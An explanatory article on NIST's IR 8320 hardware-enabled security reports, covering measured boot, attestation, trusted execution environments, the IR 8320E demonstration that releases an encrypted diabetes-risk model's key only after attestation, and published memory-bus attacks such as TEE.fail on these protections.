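# NIST's hardware-enabled security guidance and confidential computing for AI

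## What NIST's hardware-enabled security reports recommend

Hardware-enabled security means basing a computer's defenses on features of its chips, so that outsiders can check what the machine is running and other software on it cannot read protected data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department, covers the subject in its IR 8320 series of reports, which deal with servers in cloud data centers and at "edge" sites (smaller facilities close to users). *Hardware-Enabled Security* (IR 8320; Souppaya, Bartock and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general approach. The newest document in the series, a draft with the same main title (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), applies the approach to an AI model that analyzes sample health data.

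Most security software runs on top of other code. Beneath the operating system is firmware, the software stored in a machine's own chips that starts it up. Cloud servers usually also have a hypervisor, the program that divides one server among several customers' virtual machines. Anyone who alters this lower code can disable or deceive the software above it. The malware LoJax, discovered in August 2018, lived in the start-up firmware, so it survived reinstalling the operating system and ordinary virus scans missed it. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2021) use it as their example in the October draft of *Hardware-Enabled Security*. They call such attacks rare but increasing, and note that a cloud provider may need weeks to rebuild or replace the affected servers one by one.

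Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but a processor has to work on readable data, so the data normally sits unencrypted in memory while a program uses it. Other programs on the same server, or a malicious administrator, may be able to access it there.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with companies, released IR 8320 as the "foundational document" of the series. In the release notice, NIST described the companion reports A, B and C as blueprints that others can use as examples. Interagency Reports (IRs) impose no requirements, unlike Federal Information Processing Standards, which bind federal agencies. NIST's *Glossary* collects definitions from IR 8320 and many other publications, but NIST warns against treating those definitions as "official" or "preferred".

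### Checking what a server is running

A hospital might rent a virtual machine on a server in a commercial data center to run an AI model on patient records. It would want some assurance about the machine before sending the records.

Checks on a server's code must start from a component that is trusted without being checked, called the root of trust. A hardware root of trust is a hardware component that plays this part, often with its first instructions in memory that cannot be rewritten. When the server starts, the root computes a cryptographic hash of the next piece of code before letting it run. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Each piece of code then hashes the next before running it, up to the hypervisor. NIST calls this a chain of trust. Under the definition in NIST's *chain of trust* entry, taken from IR 8320, each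 module must measure the next "before transitioning control".

This is measured boot, which people often confuse with secure boot. Under secure boot, the machine checks each component against a policy and refuses to run one that fails. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that measured boot only records the fingerprint in a safe place, for somebody to verify later. A server can do both, and the hospital has reason to want this, since secure boot alone leaves it with no evidence to look at.

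The safe place is usually a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that holds the measurements in special registers. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM combines the old value *r* with the new measurement *m* and hashes the two together:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

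A simplified example, with arithmetic in place of the hash function, shows why this is useful. Each update multiplies the register's old value by 3, adds the new measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The server's main firmware measures 12, its network card's firmware 40, and the hypervisor 25. All three measurements go into one register that starts at zero.

| Component | Measurement | Register | Measurement after tampering | Register after tampering |
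|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Network card firmware | 40 | 76 | 41 | 77 |
| Hypervisor | 25 | 59 | 25 | 62 |

The hypervisor is the same in both cases, but the final value differs because the altered card firmware changed every later value in the chain. With this toy arithmetic, an attacker could hide the change by installing a hypervisor that measures 22, which brings the register back to 59. A real hash function makes finding such a value infeasible. The final value does not show which component changed or whether the change was malicious, since an ordinary firmware update also alters it.

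The hospital still has to see the register, and the server's own software might misreport it. So the TPM signs a report of its registers, called a quote, with a private key that never leaves the module. Giving another party signed evidence of what a machine is running is called attestation. A service called the verifier checks this evidence against expected values. The relying party acts on the result. Here, that is the hospital, which decides whether to hand over a decryption key. Route Fifty (2013) described an early NIST design in which the quote contained signed hashes of the firmware, the module that launched the hypervisor, the hypervisor itself and a location tag. A "trust authority" checked the signature and the hashes, and sent back an authorization token if they were right.

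The hospital can use these checks to learn what the server loaded, but they don't stop the hypervisor, even a genuine one, from reading the hospital's memory. For that the server needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and other users. TEEs have their own attestation process, which Bartock and colleagues describe in the 2021 draft. The TEE produces a signed quote with a digest of the code and fixed data inside it, and the customer compares this with the digest from when the code was built. The customer also checks the TEE's authenticity and version against certificates from the TEE's provider. The quote may include a public key, which the hospital can use to encrypt a secret that only this TEE can decrypt, without trusting any other software on the server.

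### The layers of IR 8320

NIST took two years to settle the text of the main report. The document history that NIST (2021) keeps with an earlier draft lists a white paper in April 2020, report drafts in May and October 2021, and the final version on May 4, 2022. NIST withdrew the October draft that same day, but the approach seems to have changed little. Edge Infrastructure Review's *Cloud, edge computing need hardware-based security, NIST report says*, a summary of the final text, covers the same threats and technologies as the October draft in much the same order. The definition of chain of trust is identical in the two versions, and that of confidential computing differs by one word. NIST also softened the abstract slightly, changing its description of attack surfaces from "have significantly increased" to "shifted and, in some cases, significantly increased."

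Both versions contain few outright instructions. The main one is that a data center's security strategy should start with the platform, meaning the server's hardware and firmware, because every protection higher up depends on it. Most of the rest describes what various technologies can do.

**Platform integrity**, the layer that measured boot supports, defends against altered firmware and configurations, including parts swapped or tampered with between the factory and the data center. In the October draft, Bartock and colleagues divide the work into measuring the firmware, verifying the measurements and, on some machines, automatically restoring a trusted version when verification fails. They also mention products that lock a server during shipping until someone enters a secret known only to the manufacturer and the customer.

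The value of this layer depends on the root of trust. A root with hardware protection is hard to change, while one that exists only in firmware "can easily be flashed and modified", and the draft acknowledges that not every product puts its root in read-only memory. The layer also assumes that somebody keeps an accurate list of good measurements for every firmware version in use, which is laborious in a data center with machines from several makers.

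Software can also be attacked after a clean start-up, so the report's second layer covers **protecting software while it runs**. In a return-oriented programming attack, the attacker overwrites the return addresses that tell a program where to continue, making fragments of the program's own code run in a harmful sequence. The stored program never changes, so a measurement of it would still match. One defense is a shadow stack, a second copy of the return addresses that the hardware compares with the first. Other defenses protect the tables that map a program's memory addresses to physical memory, since an attacker who controls those tables can bypass the isolation between programs.

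Memory errors are the biggest category here. About 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that security updates fix each year are of this type, by the October draft's figure. Memory tagging catches many of them by giving each block of memory a small tag and each pointer to it a matching one. With *n*-bit tags, a stray pointer matches by luck once in 2<sup>*n*</sup> times, so the chance of catching the error is

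$$1 - \frac{1}{2^n}$$

which gives 94 percent for four bits and 99.6 percent for eight, the two figures in the draft. So-called capability hardware goes further and attaches unforgeable limits to every pointer, but programmers then have to write and compile their code differently. Both approaches need support from software, and a server that has the hardware feature gets no benefit from it until that support exists.

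The same layer covers side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's secrets from indirect signs such as how long a memory access takes. The draft's main text explains the problem at some length but points only to Arm's mitigations. That is little guidance, given how much the next layer depends on isolating programs that share a chip.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

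**Data protection and confidential computing** is the layer that matters most for the hospital's records. NIST's *Confidential Computing* entry reproduces the final report's definition of the term as hardware features that isolate and process encrypted data in memory, so that it is "at less risk of exposure and compromise" from other workloads or the underlying system. This is a modest claim, and the definition doesn't mention attestation, which the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, requires in its own definition. The phrase "process encrypted data" means that the data is encrypted in the memory chips and the processor decrypts it internally to compute on it.

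The October draft describes several types of protection that differ in how much they cover. Memory encryption covers the contents of a server's memory, although some versions still require trust in the hypervisor. Application isolation puts one program, or just its sensitive part, in a TEE, and usually requires developers to build a special toolkit into the program. Isolating a whole virtual machine takes less development work. A hospital, for example, could probably move its existing system over with few changes. In 2021, Bartock and colleagues wrote that "future platform generations" would use this approach to remove the need to trust the hypervisor. In 2026, Bartock and colleagues wrote that many cloud providers offer virtual machines with TEEs.

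The TEE is meant to protect against other tenants, malware in the hypervisor, rogue firmware and malicious insiders at the cloud provider, but the customer still has to trust the processor and the company that made it. Developers decide what may pass in and out of the TEE, and the draft advises them to keep that interface to the bare minimum. The TEE will not stop a leak if the hospital's program has a bug that prints patient records on request.

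**Remote attestation** makes these checks practical across a data center with thousands of servers. A small agent on each server sends its measurements to a central service, the verifier, which compares them with a list of acceptable firmware versions and configurations. Administrators can retire an old firmware version by removing it from the list. This layer detects servers that have stopped complying with policy without anyone noticing, whether through an attack or neglect.

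In the draft's example of platform attestation, the cloud operator writes the list. This works well for an operator monitoring its own machines, but it does much less for a customer who is worried about the operator, because the operator also issues the verdict. Attestation of a TEE improves on this, since the hospital can check the quote itself against the TEE provider's certificates. The hospital then has to trust mainly the chip maker instead of the operator, which is a good trade for many customers.

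### Placement, location and keys

The last part of the report covers cloud uses of attestation results. One is workload placement, which means allowing a program to run only on servers whose attested state and labels meet a policy. Cloud operators use programs called orchestrators, such as Kubernetes and OpenStack, to assign jobs to servers. The verifier sends its results to the orchestrator, which stores them as labels on each server. The hospital then specifies the labels its job needs, and the orchestrator considers only servers that have them.

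Besides a pass or fail result, labels can hold asset tags, which are simple attributes attached to a server, such as its location, its department or its suitability for health data under US privacy law. The agent on the server writes a hash of the tag into the TPM, and the verifier includes the tag in its report. Location was an early motive for this work. Countries have different data laws, and NIST noted in a fact sheet that an organization may want to restrict which cloud servers it uses by country.

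A location tag does not prove where a server is, because a TPM cannot sense its location. Somebody enters the location when setting up the server, and the hash shows only that the entry has not changed. If the operator moved the server to another country without updating the tag, the server would still attest to the old one. The scheme therefore assumes honest tagging and some control over the movement of equipment, neither of which the cryptography can ensure.

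Placement has another soft spot, because the orchestrator usually belongs to the cloud provider, and a compromised one could ignore the labels. Key release is the stronger tool here: the customer hands over a decryption key only after attestation satisfies a policy. The October draft gives the sequence:

1. The customer encrypts the workload, for instance a virtual machine image, and uploads it to the provider.
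2. When a server tries to start the workload, it finds the image encrypted and asks for the key.
3. The verifier evaluates the server and attaches proof of the result to the request.
4. A key broker, which is the relying party here, checks the proof against the customer's policy and releases the key. The policy can also require the broker to encrypt the key so that only that server's hardware can open it.
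5. The server decrypts the image and starts the workload.

If an orchestrator sends the job to the wrong server, that server cannot open the file it receives. The 2026 draft uses the same pattern to protect an AI model.

The key also needs protection once it is on the server. Workloads often keep keys in plain files and load them into memory, where an intruder or a carelessly taken snapshot of the virtual machine can expose them. A hardware security module avoids this by storing keys and doing the cryptographic work on a separate device. Bartock and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 draft that this is not always feasible, because cloud customers often can't attach a device to the provider's server, and using one over the network adds delay and cost.

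### Who wrote the reports, and which are final

NIST's record of the final IR 8320 lists 13 authors. Going by the affiliations in the October draft, two worked at NIST, five at Intel, two at IBM and one each at AMD, Arm and Cisco, while the last runs a security consultancy. With this mix of authors, the report covers rival technologies in one vocabulary and draws on detailed knowledge of the products. In the draft, the common text takes up 26 pages and the appendices on the five companies' technologies another 42.

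Vendors also helped to describe their own products. NIST states that naming a product implies no endorsement, and it invites other companies to contribute examples to the draft. Edge Infrastructure Review still reported a "litany of solutions recommended", which is an easy misreading of the lists. The draft's main text has no test results comparing the products, so a product's inclusion is evidence of its existence and purpose, but little evidence that it resists attack. The selection also has a gap that matters for AI, because Nvidia, whose graphics processors do much of the world's AI computing, has no appendix, and the main text describes no TEE on a graphics processor.

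NIST planned a "living document" with frequent updates, but its publication list, *Hardware Security* (2022), updated in April 2026, still has the May 2022 version. The list also shows 8320C and 8320D as drafts, almost four years after 8320C came out and three years after 8320D. NIST took comments on 8320C until June 2022, according to its *NCCoE Releases Three Publications on Trusted Cloud and Hardware-Enabled Security* (2022), and on 8320D (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023) until April 2023. The comment period for 8320E closed on July 13, 2026, and NIST's page still showed it as an initial public draft in August.

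The unfinished reports are the ones on confidential computing. 8320D and 8320E have the term in their titles, and slides by Bartock (2023) list TEEs and memory isolation among the principles of the 8320C prototype. NIST has finalized its general description of confidential computing, but it has not finalized any report in the series that demonstrates it in a prototype.

| Report | Subject | Date of listed version | Status |
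|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8320 | Layered approach to server platform security | May 4, 2022 | Final |
| IR 8320A | Prototype for securing container platforms (containers are packaged applications that share one operating system) | June 17, 2021 | Final |
| IR 8320B | Policy-based control of where containers run | April 20, 2022 | Final |
| IR 8320C | Managing and protecting machine identities, such as cryptographic keys | April 20, 2022 | Draft (April 2026) |
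| IR 8320D | Confidential computing to protect machine identities in use | February 23, 2023 | Draft (April 2026) |
| IR 8320E | Confidential computing for cloud workloads, with an AI model as the example | May 29, 2026 | Draft (August 2026) |

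## What NIST's prototypes demonstrated, from trusted servers to an encrypted AI model

Each companion report to IR 8320 describes a working prototype that NIST built with companies. Most use only one or two servers for the protected work. The early prototypes check servers before giving them jobs. The latest keeps an AI model encrypted until the machine that will run it has passed attestation.

### Trusted servers and containers

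*Trusted Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2021) describes an example hybrid cloud built with VMware software. A hybrid cloud combines an organization's own servers with rented ones. The guide, SP 1800-19, is outside the IR 8320 series but takes the same approach, and its authors come from NIST, a security consultancy and seven technology companies. The system groups attested servers into "trusted compute pools" and keeps sensitive workloads there. In the 2022 release notice, NIST said the example demonstrates that such pools can provide "the necessary security capabilities for cloud workloads". This is a broad claim to base on one example, and the notice gives no test results.

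IR 8320A applies the idea to containers. Bartock and colleagues used two Intel servers for the workloads and three mini PCs for the management software, the verifier and the Kubernetes controller. The verifier starts each check by sending the server a random number, which the TPM includes in its signed quote. This stops an attacker from replaying a quote from before the server changed.

The server also sends a log of its individual measurements, because the final register value alone does not show which component changed. In the earlier toy example, the verifier would receive the measurements 12, 41 and 25 with a signed register value of 62. It would recompute the register from the log and get 62, confirming that the log is accurate. It could then see that the network card's firmware measured 41 instead of 40.

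Kubernetes could then use the attestation results and asset tags to decide where containers ran. Administrators could also get email alerts about untrusted servers and reinstall their firmware or operating systems remotely. In 8320A, Bartock and colleagues acknowledge that checking servers this way "will not prevent attacks from succeeding", though it should reveal unauthorized changes sooner. They suggest measuring servers as often as every five minutes. But the prototype's servers record their measurements at start-up, so frequent checks would mostly catch machines that had restarted with different software. The checks could easily miss an attack on software already running.

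In IR 8320B, Bartock and colleagues added encryption of container images (the files from which containers start). A key broker released the decryption key only to a server with a good attestation report. The team also wrote two cluster policies. One logs any server that loses its trusted status or, in a stricter mode, removes it from the cluster. The other restricts a group of workloads to images from a single storage location that holds only encrypted images.

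Kubernetes normally stores passwords where some cloud administrators can read them. The 8320B prototype therefore gave each container a short-lived signed identity that included its location and details of its software. It released a password only if that identity matched a policy.

The hardware checks in 8320B relied on one physical server, because the cluster's other two worker machines were virtual. The encryption protected the container images only in storage. The prototype had no TEE, so once the server decrypted a container, the program ran in ordinary memory.

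### Protecting keys in use

IR 8320C and 8320D deal with machine identities, such as the private key that a web server uses to prove it is genuine. The prototypes in both drafts protect the key in an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE that holds part of a single program. The web server starts with only an ID for the key. When it needs the key, a key service checks the enclave's attestation evidence and returns the key, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

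The prototypes in 8320C and 8320D differ mainly in their management software, which came from Venafi in the first and AMI in the second. In both, the SGX machine was in an Intel lab and connected to management servers in a NIST lab. In 8320C, Bartock and colleagues don't explain how the components authenticate to each other, but they warn that the enclave's software must make sure it is communicating with the real key service.

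For 8320D, Bartock and colleagues tested the setup with NGINX, a common web server program. They judged success by a message in the key broker's log confirming the key transfer. The message is good evidence that the key arrived, but they report no attempt to extract it from the enclave.

### Running an encrypted AI model

The 2026 draft, IR 8320E, uses a similar key transfer to protect an AI model. Its TEE is Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, from the hypervisor. Bartock and colleagues set up a trust domain on Microsoft Azure and ran a workload in it, a small program containing a model for assessing diabetes risk.

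The aim is to protect both the model, which may have cost its developer a lot to create, and the data that users give it. If a hospital used a company's model, the hospital would care mostly about protecting the patient records, and the company would care mostly about protecting the model.

Four components take part in the key release. Besides the workload, there is Intel Trust Authority, an online service that acts as the verifier. A key broker, also Intel software, is the relying party, and a key management system stores the model's decryption key. The process runs as follows:

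1. The workload creates a public key and a matching private key, and keeps the private one. It gets a quote from the trust domain and sends it to Intel Trust Authority along with the public key.
2. Intel Trust Authority evaluates the quote and returns an attestation token, which contains its findings and the public key.
3. The workload sends this token to the key broker and asks for the model's decryption key.
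4. The broker compares values in the token with its key-release policy. If they match, it asks the key management system for the key.
5. The key management system applies its own policy and, if the request passes, gives the key to the broker.
6. The broker encrypts the key for the workload and sends it back.
7. The workload decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the model, runs the model and then clears it from memory.

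The encryption in step 6 has two layers. Call the model *M*, its key *k* and the workload's public key *p*. The broker creates a temporary key *s*, encrypts *k* with *s*, and encrypts *s* with *p*. The workload then has three encrypted items:

$$E_p(s), \qquad E_s(k), \qquad E_k(M)$$

The workload decrypts the first item with its private key to get *s*, uses *s* to decrypt the second item and get *k*, and uses *k* to decrypt the model. Someone who stole the token could send it to the broker and get a reply, but couldn't read the reply without the workload's private key.

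The separate policy in step 5 is a sensible precaution, since a mistake in the broker's policy alone would not release the key. But Bartock and colleagues print only the broker's policy, so readers can't tell what the step 5 policy checks.

A test script sent the workload five requests: get a token, get the key, decrypt the model, run it and clear it. All five returned the expected status codes. The sample patient was 37 years old and had one past pregnancy, blood glucose of 128, blood pressure of 88, skin thickness of 39, insulin of 110, a body mass index of 36.5, and a value of 1.057 labeled "dbf", which is probably a family-history score. The model returned a 1, for "high-risk".

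The model is tiny. Its file name, "diabetes-linreg.model", suggests a linear regression, which would multiply each of the eight inputs by a weight and add a constant:

$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8$$

The program would then flag the patient as high-risk if *z* was above some cutoff. If the program works this way, the valuable secret in this demonstration consists of about nine numbers.

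### Mismatches between the text and the settings

The biggest problem in the draft is the broker's policy. Bartock and colleagues write twice that the broker will release the key only if the machine uses Intel TDX and its trusted computing base is up to date. The trusted computing base is everything that the protection depends on, including the processor's firmware. But the policy they print contains this setting:

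`"enforce_tcb_upto_date": false`

Judging by its name, this setting turns off the update check. A machine with old firmware could then receive the key, even if that firmware has known security holes. The setting may be a convenience for testing, because a strict check could fail on a rented machine that the cloud provider had not yet updated. But the draft doesn't give this reason, and its main security claims depend on updates. For example, Bartock and colleagues say that the key-release process protects the key from compromise in a shared cloud "when deployed on a patched, attested platform."

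The printed policy also requires only TDX and includes no measurement of the workload's code. Elsewhere in the draft, Bartock and colleagues explain that a relying party may require a particular version of the program or model before releasing a key. Without that requirement, an attacker could run a program on a different TDX machine to request the key and save a copy, and this policy would not distinguish that program from the diabetes workload. The attacker would still have to reach the broker and get past the key management system's policy.

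Both gaps look fairly easy to fix by changing "false" to "true" and adding the expected measurements to the policy. Whoever runs the system would then have to update those measurements with each new software version, just as operators have to update lists of approved firmware.

Bartock and colleagues also make a smaller mistake by calling the process "passport" attestation in one place and "background check" in another. These are two different patterns in RFC 9334, the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body.

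In the passport pattern, a machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result and presents it to the relying party, like a traveler who gets a passport from the government and shows it at a border. In the background-check pattern, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier, much as an employer checks an applicant's references.

The demonstration follows the passport pattern, because the workload gets the token itself and takes it to the broker. Bartock and colleagues use the other label because the broker, rather than Intel Trust Authority, enforces the policy. But that doesn't distinguish the two patterns, since the relying party makes the final decision in both.

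An engineer working from the draft would need to know which pattern to build, because the choice affects how the broker works. A passport result can be out of date by the time the machine presents it, so the broker should check its age. With background checks, the broker can require fresh evidence for every request, but the verifier must then be available each time.

The setup instructions also contain mistakes. One list of steps ends with encrypting the model "with the private key", which, taken literally, would let anyone with the public key decrypt it. The later, more detailed steps use a separate decryption key, which makes more sense. A footnote to the Azure instructions gives a different machine size from the main text.

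NIST can still correct all of this before it finalizes the report. In August, NIST's page showed no public comments on the draft.

### A demonstration on one machine

Key release is most useful when the customer runs the key broker somewhere the cloud provider does not control. The sample settings in 8320E instead place the broker on the same virtual machine as the workload and give a local address for the key management system. Anyone who took over that machine would have the encrypted model, the broker and the key. The test therefore provides little evidence of how secure the system would be if only the workload's machine were compromised.

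The workload's settings file also contains the broker's administrator name and password in plain text. The setup script uses them to create the key-release policy, so an intruder who read the file could probably write a more permissive one. In 8320C, Bartock and colleagues had called keeping secret keys in ordinary files "highly discouraged yet popular".

Another setting makes the workload skip checking the broker's certificate. This does little harm while both are on one machine. If someone moved the broker elsewhere and kept the setting, an attacker on the network could pose as the broker and collect the administrator's password.

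Bartock and colleagues acknowledge most of these shortcuts. They say the plain-text secrets are there only to make the demonstration easy to configure, and that a production system should delete the broker's settings file after setup. They skip the certificate check because the demonstration uses a self-signed certificate, which no outside authority has vouched for. They also note that an administrator would normally encrypt the model before uploading it. In the demonstration, the workload encrypts the model after starting, so an unencrypted copy reaches the cloud first.

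These are normal shortcuts for a demonstration. They are more concerning in a document that Bartock and colleagues offer as a "blueprint", since some readers will copy the commands and miss the warnings.

### What the test run covers

The run does show that the parts work together. An Azure virtual machine can produce a quote that Intel's service accepts, the broker can act on the resulting token, and the workload can decrypt and run the model. This is useful to know because such parts don't always work together without changes. For 8320B, Bartock and colleagues had to modify two open-source container tools to make them work with Intel's key broker.

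Every request in the printed run succeeds. A convincing test of key release would also include requests that should fail, such as those from a machine without TDX or from one running altered code. With the printed policy, a request from a machine running altered code might well have succeeded. Bartock and colleagues also report no attacks on the TEE, the broker or the connections between them.

The test provides less evidence about protecting patient data than about protecting the model. The script runs on the same virtual machine as the workload, sends it sample values and prints the answer in readable form. A hospital would need a safe way to send real records into the trust domain from outside, and the demonstration doesn't include one. Bartock and colleagues argue that encrypting the model also protects the data from indirect exposure. That may be true of data that someone could infer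 from a stolen model, but protecting a new patient's record depends on the TEE and a secure connection to it.

Encryption doesn't stop people from learning about a model through its outputs. Anyone who could submit enough made-up patient records to a linear model could work out a close copy without seeing the file. A developer worried about theft would also need to limit or monitor queries.

Bartock and colleagues write that relying parties can automate their checks "without significantly impacting performance or scalability", but the draft has no performance measurements, including timings for attestation, decryption or the model itself. Timings for a model this small would be of little use for judging larger systems. Its nine numbers take up 72 bytes at eight bytes each, while a language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Models of that size usually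 run on graphics processors, often several at once, and the demonstration uses none. The draft also covers only inference, meaning the use of a finished model. Training would involve much larger datasets and far more communication between machines, all of which would need protection.

Finally, Intel supplied the TEE, the verifier, the key broker and the sample code, and one of the three authors works there. The cloud provider doesn't verify its own machine, but the customer relies on Intel both to make the processor and to decide whether the processor's evidence is valid. The draft includes no test of another company's verifier or a TEE on another maker's processor, so a hospital that wanted to use several kinds of hardware would have to work out how to do that itself.

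## The Consortium's definition of confidential computing and what attacks show about it

The key release in 8320E is only as safe as the TEE that receives the key and the attestation used to verify that TEE. The Consortium, the chipmakers and NIST describe this protection differently, and the differences matter because researchers have broken the protection in several ways since 2025.

The Confidential Computing Consortium is a Linux Foundation group of hardware makers, cloud providers and software developers. It hosts open-source projects and publishes definitions, but leaves formal standards to other bodies. It defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by processing it in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

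### The definition and its terms

In the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020), last revised in November 2022, a TEE has to provide "a level of assurance" of three properties:

- Data confidentiality: unauthorized parties cannot view data while the TEE is using it.
- Data integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter that data.
- Code integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter the code running in the TEE.

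A hospital running a diabetes model would need all three properties. Without code integrity, an intruder could replace the program with one that copies out every patient record. The definition treats hiding the code itself as optional. A model's weights probably count as data, so data confidentiality would cover them.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) names systems by how much runs inside the TEE. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside it, protected from the hypervisor and other virtual machines. A confidential container or process is a smaller unit that also needs protection from other software in the same TEE. A confidential library is a part of a program that runs inside the TEE while the rest of the program runs outside.

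In NIST's 8320E demonstration, the workload and the key broker are containers on one virtual machine, and the draft describes no hardware isolation between them. In the Consortium's terms, they are containers *in* a confidential virtual machine, whereas a buyer who heard "confidential container" would expect hardware isolation between them.

The Consortium's 2021 definition did not include the word "attested". The addition matters because a remote customer can't otherwise tell a real TEE from an ordinary server whose owner claims it has one, so the hospital could send its records to a machine with no protection. The technical paper still lists attestability among the things a TEE "may also provide", but the terminology paper makes it a requirement for confidential computing. So a TEE can exist without attestation, but using one that isn't attested doesn't count as confidential computing.

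Academic critics had raised problems with the definitions in April 2021, and in a published review they called the 2021 wording incomplete because it omitted attestation. The revision added attestation, but some of their other objections still apply. They pointed out that hardware security modules also satisfy all three properties, so the properties don't single out TEEs. They also found that the Consortium contradicted itself by drawing TPMs as a type of TEE in a diagram but stating in a table that TPMs protect only keys.

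The critics also complained that the Consortium never describes the "unauthorized entities". This seems a little unfair, since the technical paper gives examples, including the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. The critics' best point is that "a level of assurance" has no minimum. They wanted a definition that states what counts as a successful attack and how powerful the attacker may be. Without that, nobody can use the definition to decide whether a product is still a TEE after researchers have extracted its keys.

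### How NIST's wording differs

Bartock and colleagues cite the Consortium's technical paper in IR 8320E but don't adopt its definition. They formally define only "trust", "trusted" and "trustworthy". They describe confidential computing mainly as encrypting data while a machine processes it, and the definition in IR 8320 also refers to encrypted data. The Consortium calls encryption the most common technique but doesn't require it.

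NIST's wording and the Consortium's definition both cover the main server products, because Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP (which, like TDX, isolates whole virtual machines) all encrypt memory and support attestation. They could differ over a small device whose chip keeps other programs out of the TEE by checking every memory access but leaves the memory unencrypted. If the device supported attestation, it would meet the Consortium's definition, but NIST's wording would seem to exclude it.

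The difference is small for AI servers, especially since 8320E treats attestation as essential throughout. But NIST's emphasis on encryption could lead readers to trust encryption too much. The memory-bus attacks below show that someone who observes encrypted memory closely can still learn secrets from it.

### Which attacks a TEE should withstand

The Consortium's goal is that a TEE should make it so hard for a machine's owner or operator to access the data that the attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". Malicious software on the host and attacks on attestation protocols are both in scope.

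The Confidential Computing Consortium also considers "basic physical attacks" in scope. These include plugging attack devices into existing ports, extracting data from chilled memory chips, and monitoring the bus, the wiring that carries data between the processor and memory. The Consortium excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping open a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. It also excludes tampering during chip manufacture and attacks that only make a service unavailable. It leaves the status of some attacks unclear, particularly integrity and replay attacks, and says vendors differ on them.

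The chipmakers exclude more attacks than the Consortium does. AMD puts physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and Intel excludes attacks that use a device on the memory bus. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, wrote that threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks". That is true of these products but not of the paper by the Consortium, of which Intel is a member.

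Bartock and colleagues don't discuss physical attacks in 8320E. They qualify their claims, writing that protection holds on a "patched, attested platform" or "under normal operation". The first condition is reasonable for firmware flaws, but the second is hard to apply because an attack is never normal operation. A hospital couldn't tell from the draft whether the design is meant to protect its records from a data-center technician.

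### Reading encrypted memory from the bus

Server TEEs use deterministic memory encryption. For a memory key *K*, an address *a* and data *m*, the memory chip stores

$$C = E_K(a, m)$$

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. If it writes 0, 1, 1, 0 to one address, for example, someone watching the bus might see 7F, 2C, 2C, 7F. The watcher can't decrypt either value, but can see when the data repeats. A watcher who knows something about the program may then be able to work out which encrypted value stands for which number, and eventually recover a secret key.

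*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's older SGX design for PCs had better protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version supports a terabyte. Giving up some protection for more memory was understandable, since a 140-gigabyte language model would not have fitted in the older design.

Three research projects exploited the weakness with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, said that attack's interposer cost less than 50 euros. The device redirects memory addresses so that an attacker can corrupt or replay encrypted data, according to The Hacker News (2025). The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observed traffic on the memory bus. They told The Hacker News (2025) that they had extracted attestation keys, which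 would let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware. Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that this left blockchain and cloud systems at risk.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | TEEs affected | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, and the ability to alter it |
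| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | SGX | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

TEE.fail matters most for 8320E because it works on TDX, the TEE in NIST's demonstration. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system, and a dishonest operator has both. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a description of an attack as taking three minutes, and such an attack is also hard to call long-term or invasive.

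The machines whose Intel keys were extracted had the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel's attestation system fully trusted them. They were therefore patched and attested, as 8320E recommends.

The team also got past Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors, which depends on the CPU's TEE to confirm that the rest of the machine can be trusted. They presented another computer's attestation as their own, then ran programs, including the front end of a language model, without TEE protection. A customer who checked the service's attestation would have seen a valid result.

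Intel and AMD both replied that these attacks are out of scope. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the DDR5 research does not change its earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. It had given the Battering RAM researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

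The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software updates cannot fix the flaw, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them the same about its current memory encryption. Intel recommended protecting servers physically and said another encryption feature on some Xeon processors offers additional protection. AMD did issue updates in December 2025 for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered the attack outside its threat model.

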